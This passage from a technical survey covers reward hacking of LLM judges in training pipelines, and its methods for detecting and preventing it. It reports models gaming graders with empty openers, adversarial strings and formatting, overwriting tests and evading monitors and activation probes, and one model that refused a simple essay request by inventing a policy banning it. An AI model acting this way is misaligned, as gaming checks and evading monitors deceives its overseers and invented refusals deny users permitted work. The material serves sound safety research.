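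Rules can be exploited too. The planner could earn the personalization reward just by mentioning the student's listed skills. One result suggests that it did more. When only the profile changed, the larger planner's plans changed structure more than those of any competing system, as measured by a program that ignored wording. But random variation between plans could also raise that measure.

Judges still had an indirect influence. One filtered the lesson plans that the planner first learned to imitate. Its decisions agreed with people's 87% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time on whether a plan was truly adapted to the student, where it was slightly too lenient. Judges also provided many of the final scores, and the researchers list six safeguards for these:

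- No judge is the model that wrote the training plans, and no judge contributes to the reward.
- Each aspect of quality gets its own call to the judge.
- Judges compare each pair of plans in both orders, and a change of verdict counts as a tie.
- The satisfaction score compares plans with a reference plan.
- Several measures use no language model for scoring.
- Two graduate students graded 100 examples for personalization, and the researchers required the judge to agree well with them.

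The first safeguard does the most to prevent exploitation, because the planner never trains on the judges' scores. The others mostly make the evaluation less biased or noisy. One conflict remains because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each served as both a judge and a competing planner. The panel preferred both models to PersonalPlan, and a preference for their own style might explain part of that result.

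The solve rate is also a weaker measure than the main text suggests. According to the appendix, GPT-5.4 decides whether a simulated student's closing comments show understanding, whereas the main text describes the solve rate as the share of lessons that end with correct code. The smaller PersonalPlan model had the second-highest personalization rating of the nine planners (0.70) but the lowest solve rate (77%). The larger one had the highest rating (0.76) and tied for the best solve rate (92%). Testing real students on new programming problems after the lessons would show whether either planner teaches them well.

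## How exploitation can be detected

Detecting exploitation means comparing how much the judge's score rose with how much the system's output improved. Write J for the average score from the training judge and G for the average from a gold measure on the same scale. The amount of exploitation is then

(J after − J before) − (G after − G before).

In the preamble experiment by Alazraki and colleagues, where the judge and the human raters used the same scale, this difference is 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62 points.

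A constant bias in the judge cancels out of the difference between its gain and the gain in people's scores, but a judge that spreads its scores more widely than people do can produce a difference without any exploitation. If it awards two points for every point that people award, a real improvement of 0.3 raises its score by 0.6 and leaves a difference of 0.3. The clearest sign of exploitation is therefore a judge's score that rises while the gold measure stays flat or falls.

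It also helps to measure repeatedly during training. Yang and colleagues trained a model to answer medical questions and graded it every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% within 600 steps. Comparing only the start and end of training would not have separated the early improvement from the later decline.

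*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a more specific measure. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three frontier models on their panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so the number of rejected criteria matters too.

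### Errors that judges share

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a held-out judge instead. A rise in the training judge's scores can come from real improvement, from errors that other judges share, and from errors that only the training judge makes. A held-out judge exposes only the last kind of error.

When Liu and colleagues at LinkedIn used a held-out judge, the apparent gain shrank by more than half, but errors that this judge shares with the training judge could still account for some of the remaining gain.

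In the preamble experiment, scores from the three held-out judges also rose substantially. Subtracting their gains from the training judge's gain would have given an exploitation estimate of 0.15 to 0.33 points, about a quarter to a half of the estimate based on human ratings. The comparison is rough because the judges use their scales differently.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

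n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine, which makes it worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations for labelling products were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so choosing a judge from another family helps somewhat. But as more judges are added, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.34, that limit is about 2.9. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in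 model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

These studies measured judges' errors on ordinary outputs. Training favours outputs that one judge scores too highly, and other judges may be more or less likely to overrate those than ordinary outputs.

A held-out judge that uses the training judge's rubric will also miss faults in the rubric. In one medical run described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three frontier models used as judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics placed about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, so adding material usually raised the score. Training also made the answers much longer,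 so a preference for length can't explain why the judges favoured the untrained model.

### A diagnosis using known answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes how several simple tests explained a suspicious result. The models wrote the final answers themselves, so the result is not direct evidence about upstream components, but most of the tests would also work on a pipeline.

Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. In the run that stood out, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with the known ones. Starting around step 400, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, appeared to jump from about 5% to about 95%. Because GPT-4o judged both training and evaluation, its scores alone could not show whether the improvement was real.

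A program then searched the responses to 150 SimpleQA questions for the known answer or its main words. GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of the model's responses before training and 31.3% after, a rise of 26.0 points. The gold measure, which is the share of responses where the program found a match, fell by 1.3 points, from 8.0% to 6.7%. The difference between the two changes is 27.3 points. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so much lower than the 95% seen during training.

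A word search can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but that would explain this result only if the search missed far more of them after training than before.

Su also had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA scores ranged only from 32.0% to 34.0%, which rules out an unlucky grading run. But repeated grading can't reveal a bias, because a biased judge can make the same mistake every time.

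The trained model's style changed noticeably. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained invented "Key context" sections, compared with at most 13%.

To test whether layout affected the grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and lists to existing responses without changing the answers, then graded them again. Su repeated the reformatting with GPT-5 as a check. The table shows the share of responses that the GPT-4o judge accepted.

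| Qwen3-4B responses | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| After training, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After training, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score by 12 to 15 points, about half the gap between the two models. Layout therefore seems to explain much of the exploitation, and the invented context may explain some of the rest.

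Su argues that the trained model had nothing left to gain from better formatting. Three of the four results fit this claim, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised the trained model's SimpleQA score by 10 points. Su doesn't report checking that the reformatted responses kept the same answers. A strong model like GPT-4o might have corrected some answers, so a program should compare the final answers before and after reformatting.

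Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. The problem had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so its absence doesn't show that the new prompt solved it.

### Removing or swapping the component

Developers can remove or replace the upstream component of a pipeline while keeping the downstream model and the questions the same. Any change in the answers beyond random variation then comes from the component.

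Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, used this design to study video question answering. An upstream component chose eight frames for a frozen model. The questions were multiple-choice, so a program graded the answers and there was no judge to exploit. On 900 questions, none of the selection methods significantly beat evenly spaced frames. The best gained 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 5.0.

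In one of the same study's swap tests, Lin meant to add soundtrack transcripts to the model's prompt, but no transcripts existed for those videos. The apparent benefit of the transcripts had come entirely from other changes. Developers should therefore log exactly what the downstream model receives.

A model swap can also include a control that removes the suspected cause of a gain. Lin replaced the answering model with one that could process sound, and accuracy on questions about music videos rose by 15.1 points. When Lin silenced the soundtrack, 92% of the gain remained, so hearing the music explained little of it.

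A similar placebo for prompt writers would give each question a preamble written for a different question. This is a proposal, not a published test. If the judge's score stayed high, the prompt writer would mainly be adding a general style. The preambles that Alazraki and colleagues generated without seeing the question already suggest this. A general style can still be useful, so this test can't identify exploitation by itself.

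A swap scored only by the training judge has the same limitation, because it shows how much the component adds to the score but not whether the answers improved. Alazraki and colleagues avoided this problem by also using gold measures. Adding an untrained preamble writer, which is also a proposal, would separate the effect of training from the effect of having any preamble.

### Changing the layout and reading the component's text

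Nobody seems to have published a layout test on the answers from a trained upstream component. Developers could reformat the answers produced without the component, as proposed earlier for the preamble experiment. They could also remove headings and lists from the answers produced with it, which should eliminate most of the score gain if layout caused it.

Layout tests would miss exploitation through content, such as the ordinary arithmetic mistakes that judges accepted in Wang's experiments.

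Developers can also read what the component writes, unlike an outside evaluator who receives only the final answers. Reading it would have immediately revealed the copied queries at LinkedIn and the nonsense from the Llama preamble generator. Reading is less useful when the text is fluent, as with the Command R7B generators. A perplexity filter and human readers also failed to detect those generators' effect on the answers.

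A proposed, more systematic version of this check would log the component's text throughout training and track its length, its most common phrases and how much it copies from the input. A sudden change would not prove exploitation, but developers could use it to choose which outputs to check with a gold measure.

### How many answers a test needs

Small tests can easily miss exploitation or mistake chance for improvement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. For pass-or-fail grades on two separate sets of questions, it becomes

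n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

Here n is the number of graded answers per version, p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

When pass rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so detecting a change of five percentage points takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 answers per version, or 3,140 in total.

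Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions whose grades change matter. If a share d of the grades change, detecting a difference of δ takes roughly 7.85 × d / δ² questions. In one of Lin's comparisons, 37 of 200 grades changed (d = 0.185). At that rate, detecting a five-point difference would take about 580 questions, each answered by both versions.

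The table gives the smallest difference that suites of various sizes can detect with 80% power, in percentage points.

| Cases in the suite | Separate questions | Same questions, 18.5% of grades change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | Not detectable |
| 50 | 28 | 17 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 200 | 14 | 8.5 |

These approximations are less accurate for the smaller suites. With 20 cases, only about four grades would change. Even if all four changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce a result that uneven one time in eight. An exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six changes, even if all are in the same direction. Suites of 20 to 100 cases, like the larger ones in Wahi's study of prompt revision, can therefore detect a collapse but not a gradual loss of a few points.

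Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the full 900. One selection method gained 1.2 points on all 900 questions but appeared to do harm in 35.8% of the smaller sets.

Sampling several answers to each question makes smaller differences detectable when the answers vary a lot. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller accounted for the grouping.

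Measuring exploitation directly can take fewer gold labels than measuring a change in accuracy. The direct measure is the judge's grade minus the gold grade, averaged over answers and compared before and after training. Answers on which the two grades agree contribute zero. If the grades disagree on 10% of answers, detecting a five-point change in this average takes about 7.85 × (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.05² ≈ 630 answers per version. If training increases the disagreements, the number will be somewhat higher.

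### Searching the training logs

Some methods look for signs of exploitation in the training run itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests such methods on training runs with a deliberately biased judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word.

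Since the researchers knew the score without the bonus, they could date the start of exploitation to the point when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They repeated the calculation with twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Exploitation developed in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started latest when the rewarded feature had rarely accompanied good answers early in training, so a short trial run could easily end before it began.

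The researchers then built RHDA, an LLM agent that searches training logs. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from any step and write programs to analyse them, but it can't see the bonus. They compared it with the coding agent Claude Code and with simple monitors that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Exploited runs missed | Average error in dating the start | Approximate cost per run |
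|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 20 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 33 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 of 6 | 45 steps | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 46 steps | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps | $0.003 |
| Simple monitor that also sees scores | 3 of 6 | 100 steps | $0.003 |

The simple monitors assessed each step separately, which makes gradual changes hard to notice. A friendly closing sentence looks harmless in one response and becomes suspicious only when nearly every response has one. The agents could compare early and late responses, test a hypothesis and narrow down when the change began.

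RHDA's lead over Claude Code with the same model comes from a single run. On the other five runs, RHDA's errors total 104 steps and Claude Code's total 94. The ability to search the logs therefore seems to matter more than RHDA's particular design.

The test also didn't measure false alarms, because the researchers excluded the two runs without exploitation. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have caught all six of the others. Each run had only one planted bias, and the agents did not always identify it correctly. With a different model, RHDA reported a bias toward longer responses in a run where the judge was rewarding a warm tone.

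No one seems to have tried this kind of agent on an upstream component. The logs would need to include the component's text as well as the final answers, since the change might be easier to see in that text.

Another method uses the trained model's own probabilities. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers showed the model the rubric, had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token between the log-probabilities with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it.

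Within each of four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the panel of frontier models. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. Developers could therefore use this measure to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

However, this method can't reveal faults in the rubric. With a stronger training judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even in the medical run where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The method would also need changes for a prompt rewriter, because the rubric usually describes the final answer, not the rewritten prompt.

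### Comparison of the tests

| Test | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's gain minus gold gain | A gold measure on the same scale and enough graded answers | Any quality that the gold measure leaves out |
| Held-out judge | A judge from another model family | Errors that judges share, and faults in a shared rubric |
| Judging with and without the rubric | Strong judges and answers from before and after training | Errors that the judges make in both conditions |
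| Search for known answers | Questions with known answers | Correct answers in different words |
| Repeated grading | Several verdicts on the same answers | Any consistent bias |
| Removing or swapping the component | Control of the pipeline and a gold measure | Small effects, unless the test is large |
| Preamble from another question (proposal) | Component text for many questions | Exploits tailored to each question |
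| Layout test on a pipeline's answers (proposal) | Reformatting that preserves the content | Exploitation through content |
| Reading the component's text | Access to its output, ideally throughout training | Fluent text with a hidden effect |
| Agent that searches training logs | Responses and scores from many steps | Possibly subtle or combined exploits; false-alarm rate unknown |
| Self-internalization gap | A rubric and the model's probabilities | Faults in the rubric |
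| Planted impossible cases | Cases that only cheating can pass | Persuasive wording |
| Exposure audit before training | Samples from the starting model and the judge's false-positive rates | Patterns too rare to appear in the samples |

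## Whether stronger judges and tighter limits prevent exploitation

Developers who find that a component exploits its judge can fix the judge, limit how much training changes the component, or penalize the exploitation directly. Researchers have tested these measures almost entirely on models that write the final answer, so applying the results to prompt rewriters, retrievers and planners requires some extrapolation.

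### Training a judge to reject empty openers

After Zhao and colleagues traced their collapsed training run to empty openers such as "Thought Process:", they trained judges to reject them. They started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of these, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step solution, and the researchers kept only its first sentence, which usually states the problem's goal without solving it. They labelled these sentences as wrong and trained two judges, called Master-RM, on the combined data. None of the ten strings in their test appeared in the added examples.

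| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Same model, trained on the original 160,000 responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on graded responses, and the added examples removed most of the remaining errors. They didn't make the smaller judge too strict. Its agreement with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without them and 0.80 for the untrained model.

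Having an ordinary judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable substitute. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Strings that were not on the list

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for other short strings that judges accept in place of an answer. They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, at least one of the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems.

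This is a worst case, because a problem counts if any string in the pool works on it, and one pool contained 936 strings. The median string worked on about 30% of problems. The strings were also much less effective when added to a wrong solution than when they replaced the whole response.

Master-RM resisted the new strings fairly well. It wrongly accepted them on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the dataset, compared with almost none for the original ten strings. When the researchers added the strings to wrong solutions, it rejected every solution. But the search had targeted other models, so a search aimed at Master-RM might find more strings that it accepts.

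Li and colleagues then fine-tuned another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to reject strings of this kind. Its false-positive rate on strings from other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. To test whether this helps during training, they ran GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, ten times against each version of the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

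| Result | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Accepted answers that were correct, MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy during training, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |

This is good evidence that hardening a judge can prevent this kind of collapse, because the model found the exploits itself. But most of the exploits were simple. Under the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty.

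Resisting known strings does not make a judge safe to train against, as another judge in the same study shows. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, was the most resistant of the ten judges tested and accepted the new strings on at most 4% of problems. Yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. It approved solutions that broke off before reaching an answer because it made up the missing answer.

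### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning are harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score directly, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first. Each judge's scores then served as the reward for training small models on general requests.

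The trained models exploited every judge that scored directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They earned nearly perfect scores from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request.

With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. But in the best-known case, the researchers read the answers of a trained Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay about good habits, it refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to counter the strategy, without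 success.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5. Models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on the benchmark.

So gpt-oss-120b was a stronger judge with errors of its own, not a gold measure in the sense used here. The reasoning judges may have learned some of its errors along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, models exploited them in much the same way as they exploited the judges that scored directly.

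A judge's agreement on ordinary answers also did not predict whether it would fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics reached 89.7 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet scores from gpt-oss-120b fell when models trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge and rose when they trained against the 4-billion-parameter one.

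### Making the judge answer first

A judge that sees only a question and a proposed answer may rate how plausible the answer looks. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on their answers to grade-school math problems. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. The share of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

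Stronger judges and panels also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share accepted rose from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 44% to 55% for a panel of judges from three model families that all had to agree. Training against the panel from the start did not solve the problem.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer first and accept the proposed one only if the two matched. Telling the judge to recompute the solution with the proposed answer in view left the rate at 71.9%. When Zhou used the committed answers as the training reward, the rate stayed at zero.

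If the judge works out its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

That ceiling is useful only if the judge is good at the task. Gozel applied the method to the program search described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

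| Task and judging method | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges, ordinary judging | 90 | 93 |
| Merging ranges, judge commits first | 0 | 0 |
| Reading durations, ordinary judging | 37 | 41 |
| Reading durations, judge commits first | 50 | 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's program was wrong, so the search was rewarded for reproducing its mistake. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden checks, exactly the same share as the judge's program, but their evaluation score was 0.99. The ceiling still held, but it is 100% on any task where the judge always makes the same mistake.

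The success on the other task may also have involved luck. Opus 4.8 had written a correct range-merging program in only one of three attempts. At that rate, it would commit to a correct program in both of two independent runs one time in nine, though three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the same task in all three attempts. As an ordinary judge, it gave high scores to only 4 of 96 programs that failed the hidden tests. This fits Wang's finding that judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be exploited less deeply. A developer can so learn a lot about a judge by asking it to solve the tasks before using its scores as a reward. This check cost Gozel about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

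Few developers probably use this method yet. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one. Nine had the judge work out the answer with the proposed one already in view, the version Zhou had found ineffective.

Careful judging instructions can be enough to prevent exploitation when answers are very easy to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers and saw only the final expression. The model learned to exploit the judge under three sets of instructions, but not under the most explicit set. With that set, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers.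 However, Simonds and colleagues could use the program to see which instructions failed, and open-ended tasks have no such program.

### How much protection a KL limit gives

Instead of improving the judge, developers can limit how far training changes the component. Wahi gives a bound on how much harm a judge's errors can then do. Define the *gap* as the average judge's score minus the average true quality. For a given KL divergence between the trained and original outputs,

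change in the gap ≤ M × √(KL/2).

M is the width of the range of possible judging errors. If scores and quality both lie between 0 and 1, an error can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so M is 2.

The bound follows from two facts. The averages of a quantity with range M under two distributions differ by at most M times the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in the probability that the distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2).

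A frozen downstream model makes the bound easy to apply to an upstream component. Let π₀ be the component before training, π the component after training, and m the frozen model. The trained system produces a text p and an answer a with probability π(p | q) × m(a | q, p). To calculate the KL divergence for these pairs, one averages the logarithm of

[π(p | q) × m(a | q, p)] / [π₀(p | q) × m(a | q, p)] = π(p | q) / π₀(p | q).

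The frozen model's probabilities cancel, so the KL divergence for the pairs equals the divergence for the component's texts. The divergence for the answers alone can't be larger than this, a result known as the *data-processing inequality*. It can be much smaller, for example if a rewriter changes its wording completely but the answers stay the same.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the component moves:

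| KL divergence of the component's texts | Largest possible change in the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 0.1 |
| 0.02 nats | 0.2 |
| 0.125 nats | 0.5 |
| 0.5 nats | 1.0 |
| 2 nats or more | 2.0 (no constraint) |

The gap ranges from −1 to 1, so it can change by at most 2. If the judge is right on average before training, the average gap starts at 0 and can rise by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative from 0.5 nats upward.

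Training usually moves models much further than this. In Wang's experiments, which used no KL penalty, exploitation began at 5.0 to 7.3 nats for a small model with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats for a larger model with a 7-billion-parameter judge. These figures are at least 250 times the 0.02 nats that would guarantee a change of no more than 0.2. They aren't safe limits for other systems, because a component can exploit a judge after moving much less.

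The rewriter in the earlier example starts out asking for a reference in one of every hundred rewrites. Learning to ask every time requires a KL divergence of at least ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A limit of 0.02 nats would let it raise the share from 1% to only about 3.6%. That would limit the exploit, but it would also prevent the rewriter from learning a useful instruction that it started out writing just as rarely.

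A KL penalty can also guarantee a limit on divergence if its weight β is large enough. A component that does better than the original on the penalized objective must gain at least β × KL in score. By Pinsker's inequality, a score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), so KL ≤ 1/(2β²), and guaranteeing a limit of 0.02 nats takes a weight of 5. At 0.1, the largest weight among the systems described earlier, the divergence is guaranteed only to stay within 10 nats, because the score can't rise by more than 1 and 1/0.1 = 10. This is tighter than the 50 nats the Pinsker formula gives, but still far too much divergence to give any protection.

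### Why the size of a change is not enough

The same bound applies to best-of-n selection, whose KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With two candidates, the divergence is at most 0.19 nats, so the gap can change by at most 0.62. With 20 or more, the bound no longer limits the change in the gap.

A simpler limit is more useful for rare exploits. Selection can return an exploit only if a candidate contains it, so an exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs can appear in at most 1.6% of those selected from 16 candidates. This limit does not protect against errors that are already common, like the faulty programs in Gozel's experiment.

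Wahi uses a small calculation to show why a larger change to a system is not always more dangerous. The system chooses among three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, but the judge gives one of them a perfect score. The gap between the average judge score and the true quality therefore starts at 0.33. One method can move the system by 0.280 nats, but only away from the overrated output, so the gap can't grow. Another can move it by only 0.013 nats, but towards that output, which raises the gap to 0.40.

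Another of Wahi's calculations compares flexible training, selection and a restricted method that stands in for a limited prompt. With five possible outputs, average true quality starts at 0.31. If the judge overrates rare, poor outputs, strong optimization leaves quality at 0.40 with flexible training and close to 0.10 with selection, while the restricted method raises it to 0.60. But if the judge overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the restricted method lowers quality to 0.04. The numbers are invented, so they don't show which method is safer in practice.

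Limits on prompt edits give no comparable guarantee. A system always uses the old prompt before an edit and always uses the new one afterwards. The two distributions over prompts don't overlap, so their KL divergence is infinite even if the edit changes only one word. The divergence between the answers may still be small. Developers can measure it if they can access the downstream model's probabilities, but they can't infer it from the number or length of the edits. Wahi also notes that one permitted edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can add up over several rounds.

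A retriever that always returns the same documents for a query has a similar problem, because any change in its choice makes the KL divergence infinite. Developers can use total variation distance directly instead. If the retriever returns different documents for 10% of queries, the gap can change by at most 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, provided the downstream model is frozen. This calculation doesn't help with a stored prompt, because an edit applies to every query.

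### Penalizing exploitation during training

Another approach adds a *monitor*, a model that looks for exploitation instead of rating quality. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote programs but could also earn the full reward by overwriting the tests. They ran each version ten times.

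One study compared two kinds of monitor: Qwen3 235B, which read the output of the model being trained, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads that model's internal activations. The model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer, but in most runs it still learned to overwrite the tests.

The model learned to get past both monitors. Against the language-model monitor, the share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and printed test results also became much more common. These features were only weakly related to the monitor's mistakes, so they explain only part of its failure. Against the probe, the model first found exploits that the probe missed, then changed its internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

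A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. The researchers simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to learn.

The rewards in this experiment determine how accurate the monitor has to be to discourage cheating. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged answer lost 3 points. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, overwriting the tests earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it earns about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. Once the model learns to evade the monitor and fewer than 75% of exploits are caught, cheating earns more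 points on average than an honest attempt.

Checking the results with a different monitor offered limited protection. Qwen3 235B's accuracy as a monitor fell by 43% while a model was trained against it. The accuracy of three other language models on the same outputs fell by 30% to 34%, although none of them had served as the monitor during training.

Wong and colleagues found several changes that helped:

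- More capable language models lost less accuracy during training, although having them reason first helped one and hurt another.
- Lower thresholds, which flag more answers, suppressed more exploitation.
- Easier problems gave the model more chances to earn an honest reward. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easy ones.
- With a probe, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them stopped the model from changing its activations to avoid detection, but not from finding exploits that the probe missed.

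Very strong penalties could backfire. With a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, an improved language-model monitor lowered this behaviour by 23.2 points without reducing performance. In writing biographies, a similar monitor reduced made-up facts by 86.2 points, while an improved probe reduced them by only 9. They conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

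### Applying the repairs to upstream components

Researchers have directly tested only a few narrower defenses on upstream components, such as LinkedIn's rule against copying, mechanical checks on prompt edits, and planner rewards based on whether the executor succeeds. No one seems to have trained one prompt rewriter or planner against an ordinary judge and another against a hardened judge, then compared the two using a gold measure.

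Hardening a judge against empty openers would probably help less with these components, because a frozen downstream model rarely replies with a blank space. The preambles that Alazraki and colleagues trained led the downstream model to write complete answers that scored higher but were no more accurate. A developer could adapt the Master-RM method by collecting answers elicited by the component that the judge accepts but a gold measure rejects, then training the judge to reject them. The developer would need new gold labels after each round, since the component could learn to exploit other errors.

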